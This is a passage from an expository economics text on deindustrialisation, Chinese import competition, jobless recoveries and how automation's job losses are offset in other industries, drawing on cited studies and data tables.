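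New jobs did not appear everywhere, even for these women. Young women's employment fell after the switch in cities where the economy shrank most in the first years of the Great Depression, and it fell further where the slump was deeper. Young women also fared worse in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men.

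## The loss of factory jobs since the 1970s

Between 1920 and 1979, most of the growth in American employment was in services, but the number of factory workers rose too. After 1979 it began to fall. Economists call a lasting fall in manufacturing's share of jobs deindustrialisation. The number of factory jobs often falls as well, but that decline may start decades later and for different reasons.

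### When the share fell and when the number fell

Manufacturing's share of American private-sector jobs peaked at 35 per cent in 1953, according to *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (Houseman, 2018). By 2016 it was just under 10 per cent. The number of factory jobs kept growing until 1979, when it reached just over 19 million. (Urquhart's higher figure for that year comes from a different survey and an older list of industries.) About 70 per cent of the job losses since then came after 2000.

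| Period | Change in American factory jobs | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | −1.4 million | −7 |
| 1989–2000 | −0.7 million | −4 |
| 2000–2007 | −3.4 million | −20 |
| 2007–2016 | −1.5 million | −11 |

In the 1980s the losses were mainly in steel and other metals, textiles and clothing. Manufacturing employment fell slightly in the 1990s only because statisticians count workers from temporary employment agencies as service workers. Factories used about a million more of these workers, and counting them as factory workers would turn the loss into a 1.3 per cent rise. After 2000 every manufacturing industry lost jobs, and by 2014 the country had lost more than a fifth of its factories. Factories had also cut jobs in earlier recessions, but had rehired most of the workers afterwards.

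In Britain factory jobs peaked earlier, at about 9 million in 1966, and fell below 3 million by 2010. In West Germany manufacturing's share of employment peaked around 1970, at close to 40 per cent, and fell more slowly. Houseman reports that between 1998 and 2014 German manufacturing employment shrank by almost 9 per cent, far less than in the United States, while the German working-age population shrank by 4.8 per cent.

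Across the 23 most advanced economies, manufacturing's share of the workforce fell from about 28 per cent in 1970 to 18 per cent in 1994. Over those years the number of factory jobs stayed roughly constant in the United States, where total employment grew greatly, but fell sharply in the European Union, where total employment hardly grew.

### The case that productivity was the cause

Economists disagree about what caused these falls. Rowthorn and Ramaswamy argue in *Deindustrialization* (1997), along the same lines as Baumol, that the main cause was faster productivity growth in factories than in services. In *Growth, Trade, and Deindustrialization* (1999), they called deindustrialisation "the natural consequence of the industrial dynamism" of rich countries.

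They tested the idea by calculating how manufacturing's share of jobs would have changed between 1970 and 1994 if output in both sectors had stayed the same while productivity grew at the rates the rich countries actually achieved. The share would have fallen by 6.3 percentage points, compared with an actual fall of about 10. The calculation matches the case in Ngai and Pissarides's model where buyers want goods and services in fixed proportions, and the actual proportions stayed close to fixed. Manufacturing's share of national output fell steeply at current prices, but at constant prices, which remove the effect of goods getting cheaper, it was about the same in 1994 as in 1970.

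Rowthorn and Ramaswamy attribute the rest of the fall mainly to lower investment and trade, particularly trade among rich countries. The United States ran a growing deficit in manufactured goods and Japan a growing surplus, which explains why manufacturing's share of jobs fell faster in the United States. By their estimate, imports from developing countries were only one of several minor factors that together explained about 18 per cent of the fall.

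Japan's experience supports their main argument. Its surplus in manufactured goods was growing, yet manufacturing's share of Japanese jobs fell from 27 per cent in 1973 to about 23 per cent in 1994, which imports alone would not explain. The two economists also forecast that the American share could fall to 10 per cent within twenty years. It was 8.5 per cent in 2019, based on Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

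But their method takes each sector's output as given, so it cannot show why American factories did not produce more. Demand may have responded weakly to lower prices, as Bessen found for cloth and steel after mid-century, or customers may have bought imports instead.

### What American productivity figures measure

According to official figures, American manufacturing output grew almost as fast as the private economy as a whole from 1979 to 2000, after adjusting for inflation, while manufacturing's share of jobs fell. Stagnant output therefore does not seem to explain the fall, and many commentators concluded that automation had removed the jobs, as machines had done on farms.

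Houseman found that most of this growth came from one industry, computers and electronic products, which made up only about 13 per cent of manufacturing by value. Statisticians adjust the industry's output for quality. If buyers will pay 15 per cent more for a new computer because it is faster, 100 new machines count as 115 old ones. Measured output can therefore rise sharply even if factories make the same number of computers or fewer. From 1977 to 2016, the industry's measured output rose by 19,257 per cent. Output rose by 45 per cent in the rest of manufacturing and by 169 per cent in the private economy excluding computers.

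Houseman agrees that statisticians should adjust for quality, but she objects to using the result as evidence of automation. Over the same 39 years, manufacturing employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment as a whole. That gap must come from slower growth in output, faster growth in productivity, or both. Productivity accounts for more of the gap when computers are included in the figures, but output accounts for more when they are removed.

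| Measure | With computers | Without computers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output growth as a percentage of private-sector output growth, 1979–2000 | 97 | 45 |
| The same, 2000–2016 | 63 | 12 |
| Part of the employment gap due to faster productivity growth, 1977–2016 (per cent) | 85 | 39 |
| Part due to slower output growth, 1977–2016 (per cent) | 15 | 61 |

Automation accounts for only part of even the 39 per cent, because measured output per worker also rises when firms move their most labour-intensive work abroad. American sofa makers, for example, moved the cutting and sewing of covers to China but continued to build frames and stuff sofas in the United States. This raised output per remaining American worker without any new machines. The number of vehicles made in the United States fell by nearly 5 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, while the car industry's measured output rose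 by about 3.5 per cent a year.

The idea that Americans had bought enough goods fits the years before 2000 better than the years after. Adjusted for inflation, their purchases of manufactured goods grew more slowly than their purchases of services before 2000 and have grown faster since. Yet American factories outside the computer industry raised their output by only about 0.2 per cent a year from 2000 to 2016, so much of the extra demand must have gone to foreign producers.

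Houseman warns that none of this arithmetic, including her own, proves a cause. Her calculations do remove evidence for automation that had looked strong. She reviewed studies that try to establish causes and found that trade contributed significantly to the collapse in factory jobs after 2000. She found little sign that automation caused it, although industrial robots did reduce employment in the areas that used them most. Her evidence is about the United States and does much less to explain why manufacturing's share of jobs fell in nearly every rich country, including those that exported more goods than they imported. Differences in productivity and demand remain the better explanation for that slow decline across countries.

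### Places that competed with Chinese imports

China supplied 0.7 per cent of the manufactured goods Americans bought in 1991, 2.0 per cent in 2000 and 7.9 per cent in 2007. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Most economists expected trade with low-wage countries to have modest effects, because they thought people who lost factory jobs would move to other industries or towns.

In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied the effect of Chinese imports by comparing commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. A zone that made furniture or toys faced far more Chinese competition than one that made aircraft. They estimated that Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007. They had data on each zone but could not follow the individual people who had worked there.

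In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did both, using employers' records for individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. For each industry, they divided the growth in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007 by the size of the industry's American market. They averaged these figures for each zone, weighting each industry by its share of local jobs in 2000. If an industry with a tenth of a zone's jobs faced new imports worth 30 per cent of its market, it added 3 percentage points to the zone's average.

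Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, which would help local factories and hide the damage from imports. So the economists used only the part of each score that they could predict from China's exports to eight other rich countries. They also compared zones in the same part of the country with the same share of manufacturing jobs, so the differences in scores came from what the factories made.

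The table shows the effect of competition one standard deviation above the average, roughly the difference between a typical zone and a fairly hard-hit one. The first three rows are in percentage points of the working-age population in 2000, and the last row is the change in the employment rate.

| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| All other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
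| Total jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019, the loss equalled about one factory job in seven. Other sectors replaced around 60 per cent of the lost jobs in the first decade, then grew enough that the zones ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had. But the share of people in work was still lower, because the working-age population had grown even more, by an extra 3 to 5 per cent.

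The new jobs went mostly to people other than those who had lost factory work. More than half of the jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Women took about three-quarters of the net gain, and graduates took more than 95 per cent. Many of those hired had been children in 2000 or had since come from abroad. Total employment of people without degrees did not catch back up with less affected zones until 2019, and among US-born white and black Americans it was still lower. Most of the net growth was in jobs that paid in the bottom third of the national range for 2000.

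Autor and colleagues then followed only the people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. In harder-hit zones, about one fewer in every hundred of them had a job in 2010. This gap had mostly closed by 2019. For every hundred of these workers still of working age, 2.5 more had a job outside manufacturing in the same zone, while 1.2 fewer had a factory job there and 1.6 fewer had a job in another zone. Those who had been in the lowest-paid third did worst, and were much less likely to have moved up into well-paid work. Those from better-paying industries mostly found work again, but often in industries that paid less.

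These workers moved away less than similar workers elsewhere, the opposite of what most economic models predict. Autor and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that falling house prices made it cheaper to stay. Retired factory workers' federal pensions and health insurance also paid for local nurses and carers. Most of the long-run fall in factory jobs came from young people who never took factory work, especially white men without degrees, just as many farmers' children had never taken up farming.

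The comparison measures how hard-hit zones did relative to others, so it misses any effect that all zones shared, including cheaper goods. Some people recorded as out of work may have been self-employed, though a check against tax returns suggested that most were not. Results also differed between countries. Britain, like the United States, lost many factory jobs to Chinese competition. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer because they sold far more to China, and some Japanese regions gained jobs because their factories could buy cheaper parts.

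### Hidden unemployment in the British coalfields

The British coalfields lost mining jobs rather than factory jobs, but they show how an area can lose its main employer with little effect on recorded unemployment. Pits closed rapidly after the miners' strike of 1984–85 failed, often in villages that had few other jobs. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University drew up labour market accounts for these areas, which set the loss of coal jobs against every change that could offset it, such as new jobs nearby, commuting, moving away, unemployment and leaving the labour force.

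The largest change was that men left the labour force, many of them for long-term sickness benefits, which paid more than unemployment benefit and did not require them to look for work. Beatty and Fothergill did not accuse the claimants of fraud. Mining had damaged many men's health, but men with similar complaints in prosperous parts of southern England were often in work. Beatty and Fothergill compared the share of men on sickness benefits in each area with the share in places with plenty of jobs, allowed for differences in underlying health, and called the excess hidden unemployment. The estimate depends on that allowance, which nobody can measure exactly.

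Other industries created jobs in the coalfields, but slowly. By 2004 they had added about six men's jobs for every ten that the coal industry had lost there since 1981.

### Premature deindustrialisation

In rich countries, factories employed many former farm workers or their children before they began to cut jobs. The Harvard economist Dani Rodrik argues that many poorer countries are missing much of this stage. In *Premature deindustrialization* (2016), he finds that manufacturing's share of jobs and output in many developing countries has started to fall at much lower incomes than it did in the early industrial countries. Latin America has been hit especially hard, while Asian countries and exporters of manufactured goods have largely avoided this early decline.

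Rodrik blames both globalisation and labour-saving technology. Trade can spread the effects of technology to countries that do not use it. If improvements in foreign factories make shoes cheaper on the world market, a Latin American shoemaker must match the price or lose customers, even if his own methods have not changed. He then cuts jobs without the gain in productivity that helped pay for new service jobs in rich countries.

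Sen describes three studies that reject or qualify this pattern. One used newer data on low- and middle-income countries, another found no evidence that manufacturing had become less important to development, and the third found that manufacturing's share of jobs worldwide did not fall between 1970 and 2010. The last result is compatible with Rodrik's, because factory work could have moved from Latin America to Asia without reducing that share.

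It is clearer where people leaving farms have gone. *Structural Transformation around the World* sorts 39 economies into three groups. In the first, which includes India, Ethiopia and Nigeria, farming still employs the most people. In the second, which includes Brazil, China and Indonesia, services employ the most people and farming comes second. In the third, which includes Mexico, South Korea and the rich countries, manufacturing employs more people than farming. The table gives each group's average percentage of jobs in each sector in 1960–79 and in 2000–12. Business services include banking, finance and information technology, and "other services" include trade, transport, government and personal services.

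| Sector | Mostly farming | Services first, farming second | Industrialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 78.2 → 66.4 | 56.3 → 31.1 | 20.1 → 5.9 |
| Manufacturing | 4.4 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 12.0 | 22.8 → 15.8 |
| Other industry | 2.3 → 3.2 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 9.4 → 9.0 |
| Business services | 0.4 → 1.0 | 2.3 → 5.3 | 4.2 → 12.1 |
| Other services | 14.6 → 23.1 | 25.1 → 44.1 | 43.4 → 57.2 |

In the first two groups, other services gained about three-quarters of the share of jobs that farming lost, and manufacturing gained 15 per cent or less. Manufacturing's share of jobs rose slightly in both groups, so these averages show weak industrialisation rather than the early decline Rodrik describes. Individual countries in the groups could still have had early declines.

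Much of the work in other services is informal, such as selling fruit on the street or driving passengers for cash, and falls outside labour law and the tax system. Output per worker in these jobs is far lower than in factories or business services, and it grows slowly. Newcomers add little to total output and share customers with the workers already there. The sector therefore gives people work but raises their pay little, if at all.

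### When farming shrinks and fewer people work

The models of structural change in the previous section assume that everyone who leaves one sector finds work in another. Ohnsorge, Rogerson and Xie (2026) tested that assumption in *Structural Change and Jobless Development*, using data on 48 mostly developing economies from 1990 to 2018. Employment rates were higher where a larger share of the population worked in farming, and they fell substantially as farming shrank in the early stages of development. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Jobless Development* (2024), found that productivity growth and employment rates tended to move in opposite directions across many developing countries.

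They explain the pattern with a standard model in which every household needs a minimum amount of food, but they also let households choose how much to work. Suppose a family needs 100 sacks of grain a year and one adult can grow 50, so two adults must farm. If better seed lets one adult grow 100, the other can stop. Whether the second adult takes a paid job depends on wages and on what the family would give up at home. In a poor country with low wages and few employers nearby, that person may do neither farm work nor paid work.

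A model of this kind reproduces the fall in employment that the economists observe. In the model, the fall is partly a choice, since a family that can feed itself with less work is better off than before. But employment could fall by the same amount if people wanted jobs and could not find them, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart in national statistics. Historians similarly disagree about whether British women chose to work less or could not find work after machines ended hand spinning. The loss of women's farm work probably contributes too, because official figures count a woman who works on the family farm as employed, and she may find no similar work if her family moves to a town.

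The finding undermines the assumption that people who leave farming always move into other work. But it concerns the early stages of development, and the experience of rich countries shows that employment rates can recover later, as America's did when women entered paid work.

### Cheaper AI where half the workers are informal

AI could leave workers in poorer countries with fewer formal jobs to move into. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, built a model of a typical Latin American economy in which half of all work is informal. In the model, formal firms use machinery, workers and imported AI. Informal businesses use only labour, and each extra worker adds less output than the last.

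The three economists modelled a 1 per cent fall in the world price of AI. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers, which measures how readily firms use more AI relative to workers when AI gets cheaper. At an elasticity of 1.5, formal employment falls at once as firms replace some workers with AI, and the displaced workers move into informal work. Average wages still rise, because cheaper AI lets formal firms produce more, and households spend part of the extra income on informal goods and services. At 0.8, AI makes formal workers more useful, so formal and informal employment both grow, and investment rises about twice as much as it does at 1.5.

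Nobody has estimated this elasticity directly for Latin America, so the model cannot show which case is more likely. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimated in 2024 that generative AI could affect 26 to 38 per cent of the region's jobs, but that only 2 to 5 per cent were at serious risk of automation. AI has become far more capable since then. In these estimates, informal workers were less exposed than formal ones, which protects them from direct replacement but also means they gain less from the technology.

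Displaced workers also fare better in the model than they would in a real economy. People move between formal and informal work instantly and earn the same wage in both, and one representative household receives all the income. A clerk who loses a job with a pension and starts selling food on the street therefore loses nothing in the model.

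## Recoveries without new jobs, 1991 to 2015

American factories that cut jobs in a recession used to rehire most of the workers once sales recovered. From the early 1990s they rehired far fewer, and offices began to do the same. After the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09, output grew again but employment kept falling for a year or more. Economists call this a jobless recovery.

### How long employment took to recover

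A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research body, decides when American recessions begin and end. It gives output a lot of weight, so it can declare a recession over while employers are still cutting jobs. It decided that one recession ended in November 2001. By mid-2003 output was 4.5 per cent above its low point. Yet Groshen and Potter reported in *Has Structural Change Contributed to a Jobless Recovery?* that the number of jobs fell by almost 0.4 per cent in 2002 and by another 0.3 per cent by July 2003.

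The table compares six recessions using a monthly jobs index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Recession of 2007–2009* (2012). The May 2014 recovery date for the last recession comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Employment Growth and Progress Toward Full Employment*.

| Recession | Largest fall in jobs (per cent) | Months from its start until jobs regained their old level | Months from its end |
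|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1973–Mar 1975 | 1.9 | 25 | 9 |
| Jan–Jul 1980 | 1.1 | 11 | 5 |
| Jul 1981–Nov 1982 | 3.1 | 28 | 12 |
| Jul 1990–Mar 1991 | 1.4 | 30 | 22 |
| Mar–Nov 2001 | 2.0 | 46 | 38 |
| Dec 2007–Jun 2009 | 6.3 | 77 | 59 |

The depth of the 2007–09 recession explains part of the slow recovery that followed. But employers cut a smaller share of jobs in 1990–91 and 2001 than in 1981–82, and took much longer to replace them.

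Output recovered sooner than jobs, regaining its earlier peak within 18 months in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, according to Macmillan's textbook chart *Real GDP Relative to the Peak of the Business Cycle*. Leamer (2021), in *Why Are Some Recoveries Short and Others Long?*, compared eleven recoveries since 1948 and found that output regained its peak before jobs did every time. By the time jobs regained their peak, output was 2.8 per cent above its own in the recovery from the 1973 recession and 11.7 per cent above in the recovery from the 2001 recession. After 2009 output grew by only about 2 per cent a year, so that recovery was weak in output as well as in jobs.

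By the end of 2014 the number of jobs had recovered, but the employment rate had not. According to *Jobless Recoveries* (Siu and Jaimovich 2015), it was about 63 per cent in December 2007, 59.4 per cent when the recession ended in June 2009, and 59.2 per cent in December 2014. Unemployment fell from almost 10 per cent to below 6 per cent over the recovery, but mainly because the share of adults outside the labour force rose from 34.4 to 37.3 per cent. Many of them had reached retirement age, though Siu and Jaimovich doubt that the whole rise was voluntary.

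### Routine jobs that did not return

Jaimovich and Siu (2020) give the best-known technological explanation in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*. They classify a job as routine if workers can do it by following a fixed set of rules. Routine jobs include manual ones, such as operating a metal press, and clerical ones, such as filing or bookkeeping. Non-routine workers include managers, programmers, janitors and home health aides. Computers and robots are best at routine work, and most routine jobs pay middling wages, so the decline of these jobs has left more of the workforce in high-paid and low-paid work. Economists call this job polarisation.

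A firm may have the technology to replace routine workers long before it does so. Suppose an insurance company employs 100 clerks and buys software that would let 80 of them do the same work. Dismissals cost money and goodwill, so while business is good the company keeps everyone. Then a recession cuts its business by 10 per cent. It now needs only

0.9 × 80 = 72 clerks,

so it dismisses 28. When business returns to its old level, the company needs 80 clerks and hires back 8. Its output has fully recovered, but a fifth of the jobs have gone. Business would have to grow to 25 per cent above its old peak before the company needed 100 clerks again.

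Jaimovich and Siu measured the number of routine jobs per adult from 1967 onwards to see whether the country as a whole followed this pattern. In the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982, almost all the lost jobs were routine, and they came back soon afterwards. From about 1990 to 2013, routine jobs per adult fell by about 29 per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of that fall came within a twelve-month window around a recession. Between recessions the number hardly changed, so it did not recover.

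They then recalculated total employment after each of the last three recessions as if routine jobs had rebounded the way they did after the earlier recessions, keeping the actual figures for all other jobs. In this calculation the jobless recoveries disappear.

The figures for 2001 show why. Total employment per adult fell by about 2 per cent in the recession and by another 1.5 per cent over the next two years. Routine employment fell by 4.5 per cent and then by another 3 per cent, while non-routine employment stayed flat. Routine jobs made up nearly half the total, so their 3 per cent fall accounts for all of the later decline.

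This calculation shows which jobs were missing but not why they disappeared. A routine factory job can be lost to a robot or to a supplier in China, and Chinese competition grew fastest after 2001. Leamer attributes the long recoveries to the decline of factory jobs, whatever caused it. In the first eight recessions he studied, makers of durable goods such as cars and machinery cut jobs for almost a year and had restored them by the third year. In the next three recessions, the jobs did not come back. Leamer argues that an industry growing over the long run recalls the workers it lays off, but a shrinking industry has no jobs to recall them to. American states with a larger share of factory jobs had longer and deeper slumps in 2001 and 2007–09.

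### Temporary and permanent layoffs

Groshen and Potter, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noticed in 2003 that employers were no longer recalling workers as they had after earlier recessions. In a temporary layoff, both sides expect the worker to return, so employment can rise quickly when sales do. After a permanent layoff, the worker has to find a new employer, and that employer has to create a job and fill it. In the four recessions before 1990, temporary layoffs raised unemployment, and recalls lowered it again afterwards. Temporary layoffs contributed little to unemployment in the 1990–91 recession and even less in 2001. Gardner (1994), an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, likewise found that a much smaller share of people who lost jobs in the 1990–91 recession expected their employers to rehire them.

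Groshen and Potter also sorted about 70 industries by how their employment changed during each recession and the first year of recovery. If an industry lost jobs in the recession and regained them afterwards, they counted the change as cyclical. If it lost jobs in both periods, or gained them in both, they called the change structural, meaning that workers had moved between industries for good. Industries with structural changes employed about half of all workers in the recessions of the mid-1970s and early 1980s, 57 per cent in 1990–91 and 79 per cent in 2001.

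This evidence is weaker than it looks because Groshen and Potter's method cannot distinguish a permanent decline from a slow recovery. If spending stays weak for a year after a recession, industries that would eventually rehire keep losing jobs, and the method counts those losses as structural.

The Chicago Fed's *Can Sectoral Labor Reallocation Explain the Jobless Recovery?* (2003) reached the opposite conclusion. It split changes in each broad industry's share of jobs since 1954 into a long-run trend, a part that followed the business cycle, and an unexpected remainder. The remainder was smaller around 2001 than in the late 1950s, the 1970s or the early 1980s, so workers were not moving between industries unusually fast. Hiring was weak in almost every industry. The method counts the steady decline of manufacturing as part of the trend, and it misses firms that replace their clerks but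 stay in the same industry. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against Groshen and Potter's claim about industries than against Jaimovich and Siu's claim about occupations.

### The test in other rich countries

Employers in other rich countries had the same computers and robots, and routine jobs were declining there too. If technology causes jobless recoveries, those countries should have had them as well. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) looked for jobless recoveries after 71 recessions in 17 countries, including the United States, between 1970 and 2011. They compared recoveries after 1985 with earlier ones and checked whether industries with more routine work did worse.

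Across the 17 countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, by about 1.1 percentage points in the first year, but the recovery in hours worked did not slow significantly. The table shows how growth in hours changed in 28 industries, in percentage points relative to years of normal growth. "More routine" industries are one standard deviation above the average in the routine content of their work.

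| Change in hours growth after 1985 | All 17 countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average industry, first year of recovery | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Average industry, second year | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Further change in a more routine industry, first year | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Further change in a more routine industry, second year | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Only the American column fits Jaimovich and Siu's account. None of the four figures for the 17 countries differs reliably from zero. The estimate for the average industry is too imprecise to rule out a first-year slowdown as large as the American one, but the estimate for routine industries is precise enough to rule out an effect close to the American 2 points.

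Other versions of the test gave similar results. Industries whose work could be done by robots had slower recoveries before 1985, and the gap narrowed slightly afterwards. Recoveries did not become worse for workers with a middle level of education, who do much of the routine work. In one exception, industries that used more information technology added jobs more slowly in the first year of recent recoveries, though not in the second.

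The data are annual, so they give only a rough measure of turning points that fall in a particular month. But they do show the American pattern, so they can detect a large effect. Graetz and Michaels also found that after 1985, long-run employment growth in routine industries was slower in the United States but not in the other countries, so the American difference is not limited to recessions.

### Weak demand, benefits and leaner firms

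Several explanations for jobless recoveries do not depend on new technology. Panovska (2017), in *What Explains the Recent Jobless Recoveries?*, separated American output, employment and hours into permanent changes and temporary swings in demand, for 1948 to 1983 and for 1984 to 2012. After 1984, demand recovered weakly from recessions, and employment responded more strongly to demand than before. If shifts between occupations or industries were the main cause, permanent changes should have become more important relative to temporary ones, but they did not. Firms had also begun to lengthen hours instead of hiring, so their remaining staff could meet the first rise in orders.

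The United States usually extends unemployment benefits in a recession. Mitman and Rabinovich (2019), in *Do Unemployment Benefit Extensions Explain the Emergence of Jobless Recoveries?*, argue that these extensions slow hiring, because people receiving benefits can hold out for better pay, so firms create fewer jobs. Their standard model of the labour market reproduces the jobless recoveries that began in the 1990s once it includes the extensions. How much of the delay in job growth the model explains depends on how strongly wages and hiring respond to benefits.

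Other economists think firms changed how they manage staff. David Berger's theory is that firms overstaff during long expansions and cut back in recessions, and that weaker unions have made cutting back easier. Groshen and Potter report that union contracts, which often required temporary layoffs when work was slack, fell from covering 34 per cent of private workers outside farming in 1956 to 9.4 per cent in 2002. Firms also came to rely on temporary staff, and jobs at the agencies that supply these workers rose from 214,000 in 1972 to almost 4 million in 2000.

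Olney and Pacitti (2017), in *The Rise of Services, Deindustrialization, and the Length of Economic Recovery*, link slow recoveries to the growth of services. A factory can build up stock before customers return, but a restaurant has to wait for them because it cannot cook meals in advance. Olney and Pacitti estimate that the growth of services added about a year to the recovery from the 2007 recession. This helps explain why output recovered slowly, but not why employment lagged behind output.

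Slower growth in the number of people seeking work is another possible cause. *Jobless recoveries or jobless growth?* (2011), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, suggests that long-term employment growth had slowed by 2000. In the 1970s and 1980s, women entering paid work had pushed employment up even when the economy was weak. If a recession removes 2 per cent of jobs, employment recovers in one year if it grows at 2 per cent a year, and in two years if it grows at 1 per cent. This probably explains some of the contrast between early and late recoveries, but not why the number of jobs kept falling for more than a year after output began to rise.

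Weak demand and extended unemployment benefits can explain a delay in hiring, but both are temporary. The number of routine jobs per adult had not recovered by 2000 or 2007, after years of growth, so something more lasting must have eliminated those jobs. Technology and imports are the most likely causes, but they are not a full explanation, because other rich countries faced both and their recoveries did not change in the same way. The explanation that fits best is that technology and trade made many American jobs unnecessary, and that American firms, which had few union contracts to restrain them, waited until recessions to cut those jobs. Graetz and Michaels leave open how much of the pattern is due to technology and how much to American policies and institutions.

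### When automation appears in the employment figures

If firms wait for a recession to cut jobs, employment may not fall until years after a technology has made those jobs unnecessary. Anyone who counted the insurance company's clerks before the recession would have concluded that the software had eliminated no jobs. Personal computers spread through American offices during the long expansion of the 1990s, but routine employment per adult fell little until the recession of 2001. Studies of AI that cover only years of growth could miss similar job losses.

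The timing also makes the losses harder on workers. Those whose jobs disappear in a recession look for new ones when few employers are hiring, as young women did after dial telephones arrived in cities hit hard by the Depression.

This pattern comes from three recessions in one country, so it justifies caution but not a forecast. Where unions or laws make dismissals difficult, firms may cut jobs gradually by not replacing people who leave. Even American firms may do so. Groshen and Potter found that layoffs fell slightly in 2002, but firms created too few jobs to make up for them.

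In a recession, people can also easily blame machines for job losses caused by weak spending, as many Americans did around 1960. The two causes are hard to tell apart at first, and economists can see which jobs have not come back only after spending has been strong for some time.

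## Measuring whether automated jobs were replaced elsewhere, 1947 to 2018

The dial telephone removed one occupation from one city at a time, so Feigenbaum and Gross could look for the replacement jobs in the same place. Most automation is harder to trace, because the replacement jobs may appear in another industry or region. Several economists have tried to add up the gains and losses for whole economies. They mostly find that other industries made up for the lost jobs, but that the balance between lost and new work worsened for workers after about 1980.

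### Following productivity from industry to industry

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, studied 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007, leaving out farming and government. No country keeps statistics on automation itself, so they used growth in total factor productivity, which is output growth minus the growth of labour and capital. If a factory's output grows by 5 per cent and its labour and machinery together grow by 3 per cent, its total factor productivity has grown by 2 per cent.

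Productivity is calculated using labour, so a mistake in counting workers would make productivity and employment appear to move in opposite directions. To avoid this, Autor and Salomons gave each industry the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries, so the figure for Swedish paper mills came from paper mills outside Sweden. The average also picks out advances that many countries shared, which are more likely to come from technology than from one country's boom or strike.

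In textiles and clothing, productivity grew by about 2 per cent a year while hours of work fell by 4 per cent a year. In health and social work, measured productivity fell slightly and hours grew by 2.9 per cent a year. More generally, when an industry's productivity rose by an extra 2.6 per cent, its employment fell by about 1 per cent relative to other industries within five years. Its prices fell by more than its output grew, so the value of what it produced went down. Bessen found the same in textiles, steel and cars once most people had enough of the product.

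Autor and Salomons then looked for job gains in other industries. Using tables that record what industries buy from one another, they found that employment grew in industries whose suppliers had become more productive, but hardly at all in those whose customers had. They also estimated that when output in the rest of a country's economy grew by 1 per cent, employment in a typical industry grew by about 0.6 per cent. Higher productivity in any industry adds to national output, so it raises demand for workers in all the others.

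The table combines these estimates with the countries' actual productivity growth. It gives the predicted change in jobs and in the labour share (the part of income that goes to workers), in per cent a year.

| Where the effect occurs | Jobs | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry whose productivity rises | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| In industries that sell to it | +0.05 | −0.06 |
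| Everywhere, through higher total demand | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Through shifts between industries with high and low labour shares | – | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.48 | −0.27 |

The labour share figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. The gain of 0.48 per cent a year comes to about 19 per cent more jobs over 37 years. Employment in the average industry grew by about 1.3 per cent a year over the period, so productivity growth would account for a little over a third of that growth.

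The gains depended on which industries advanced. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport created many jobs in other industries, partly because they supply service industries, which employ many people. A sector can therefore help create service jobs even when its own employment barely grows.

The labour share did not recover in the same way. Autor and Salomons predict that it fell by about 10 per cent over the period, from an average of 67 per cent of income to about 61 per cent. Jobs and pay can still rise when the labour share falls. Suppose 100 workers earn 67 out of a national income of 100. If income doubles, 119 workers might earn 122 out of 200. Average pay would rise by about half, while the income of capital owners would more than double.

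Productivity growth seems to have begun lowering the labour share around 1980. In the 1970s, industries with faster productivity growth did not have falling labour shares, but from the 1980s onwards they did. Productivity growth cannot explain why the labour share fell even faster after 2000, because productivity growth had slowed by then.

### Doubts about the estimates

When Autor and Salomons presented their paper at the Brookings Institution in 2018, two other economists published detailed criticisms with it. One of them, John Haltiwanger, questioned whether total factor productivity measures innovation at all. It fell over the long run in 45 per cent of American industries, and few people would say that all those industries lost technical knowledge. Some of the decline probably comes from poor measurement, but some of it may be real. In the discussion, Robert Gordon gave the example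 of a university that keeps spending more on new buildings and sports facilities while teaching the same number of students.

Productivity can also rise without any automation. Martin Baily pointed out that American retailing became more productive largely because big chain stores replaced small shops. In the data, productivity grew fastest in electrical and optical equipment, which includes computers. As Houseman showed for American factories, much of the measured growth in that industry reflects better computers rather than less labour for each one.

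Innovation may lower productivity at first. Haltiwanger cited evidence that when a new technology arrives, many new firms enter the industry and experiment with it, and productivity rises only after the unsuccessful firms close. Workers may lose their jobs at either stage. A model that follows each change for five years could miss part of this process.

Autor and Salomons tried to answer such doubts with a second measure, the number of patents that inventors in each industry received. Industries with more patents had faster productivity growth afterwards, and their labour shares fell. The estimates for employment were also negative, but most were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Autor and Salomons did not use patents to estimate the gains in other industries.

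Those gains are the less certain part of the result. Richard Rogerson, the second critic, argued that many things besides productivity change a country's output and employment at the same time. Immigration, for example, adds workers and customers, so output and jobs both grow. Autor and Salomons estimated the effect of total demand from how output and jobs moved together, so they may credit productivity with jobs that came from a growing population. Economists usually deal with this by comparing only industries within the same country and year. Autor replied that this would remove the differences he and Salomons needed to measure.

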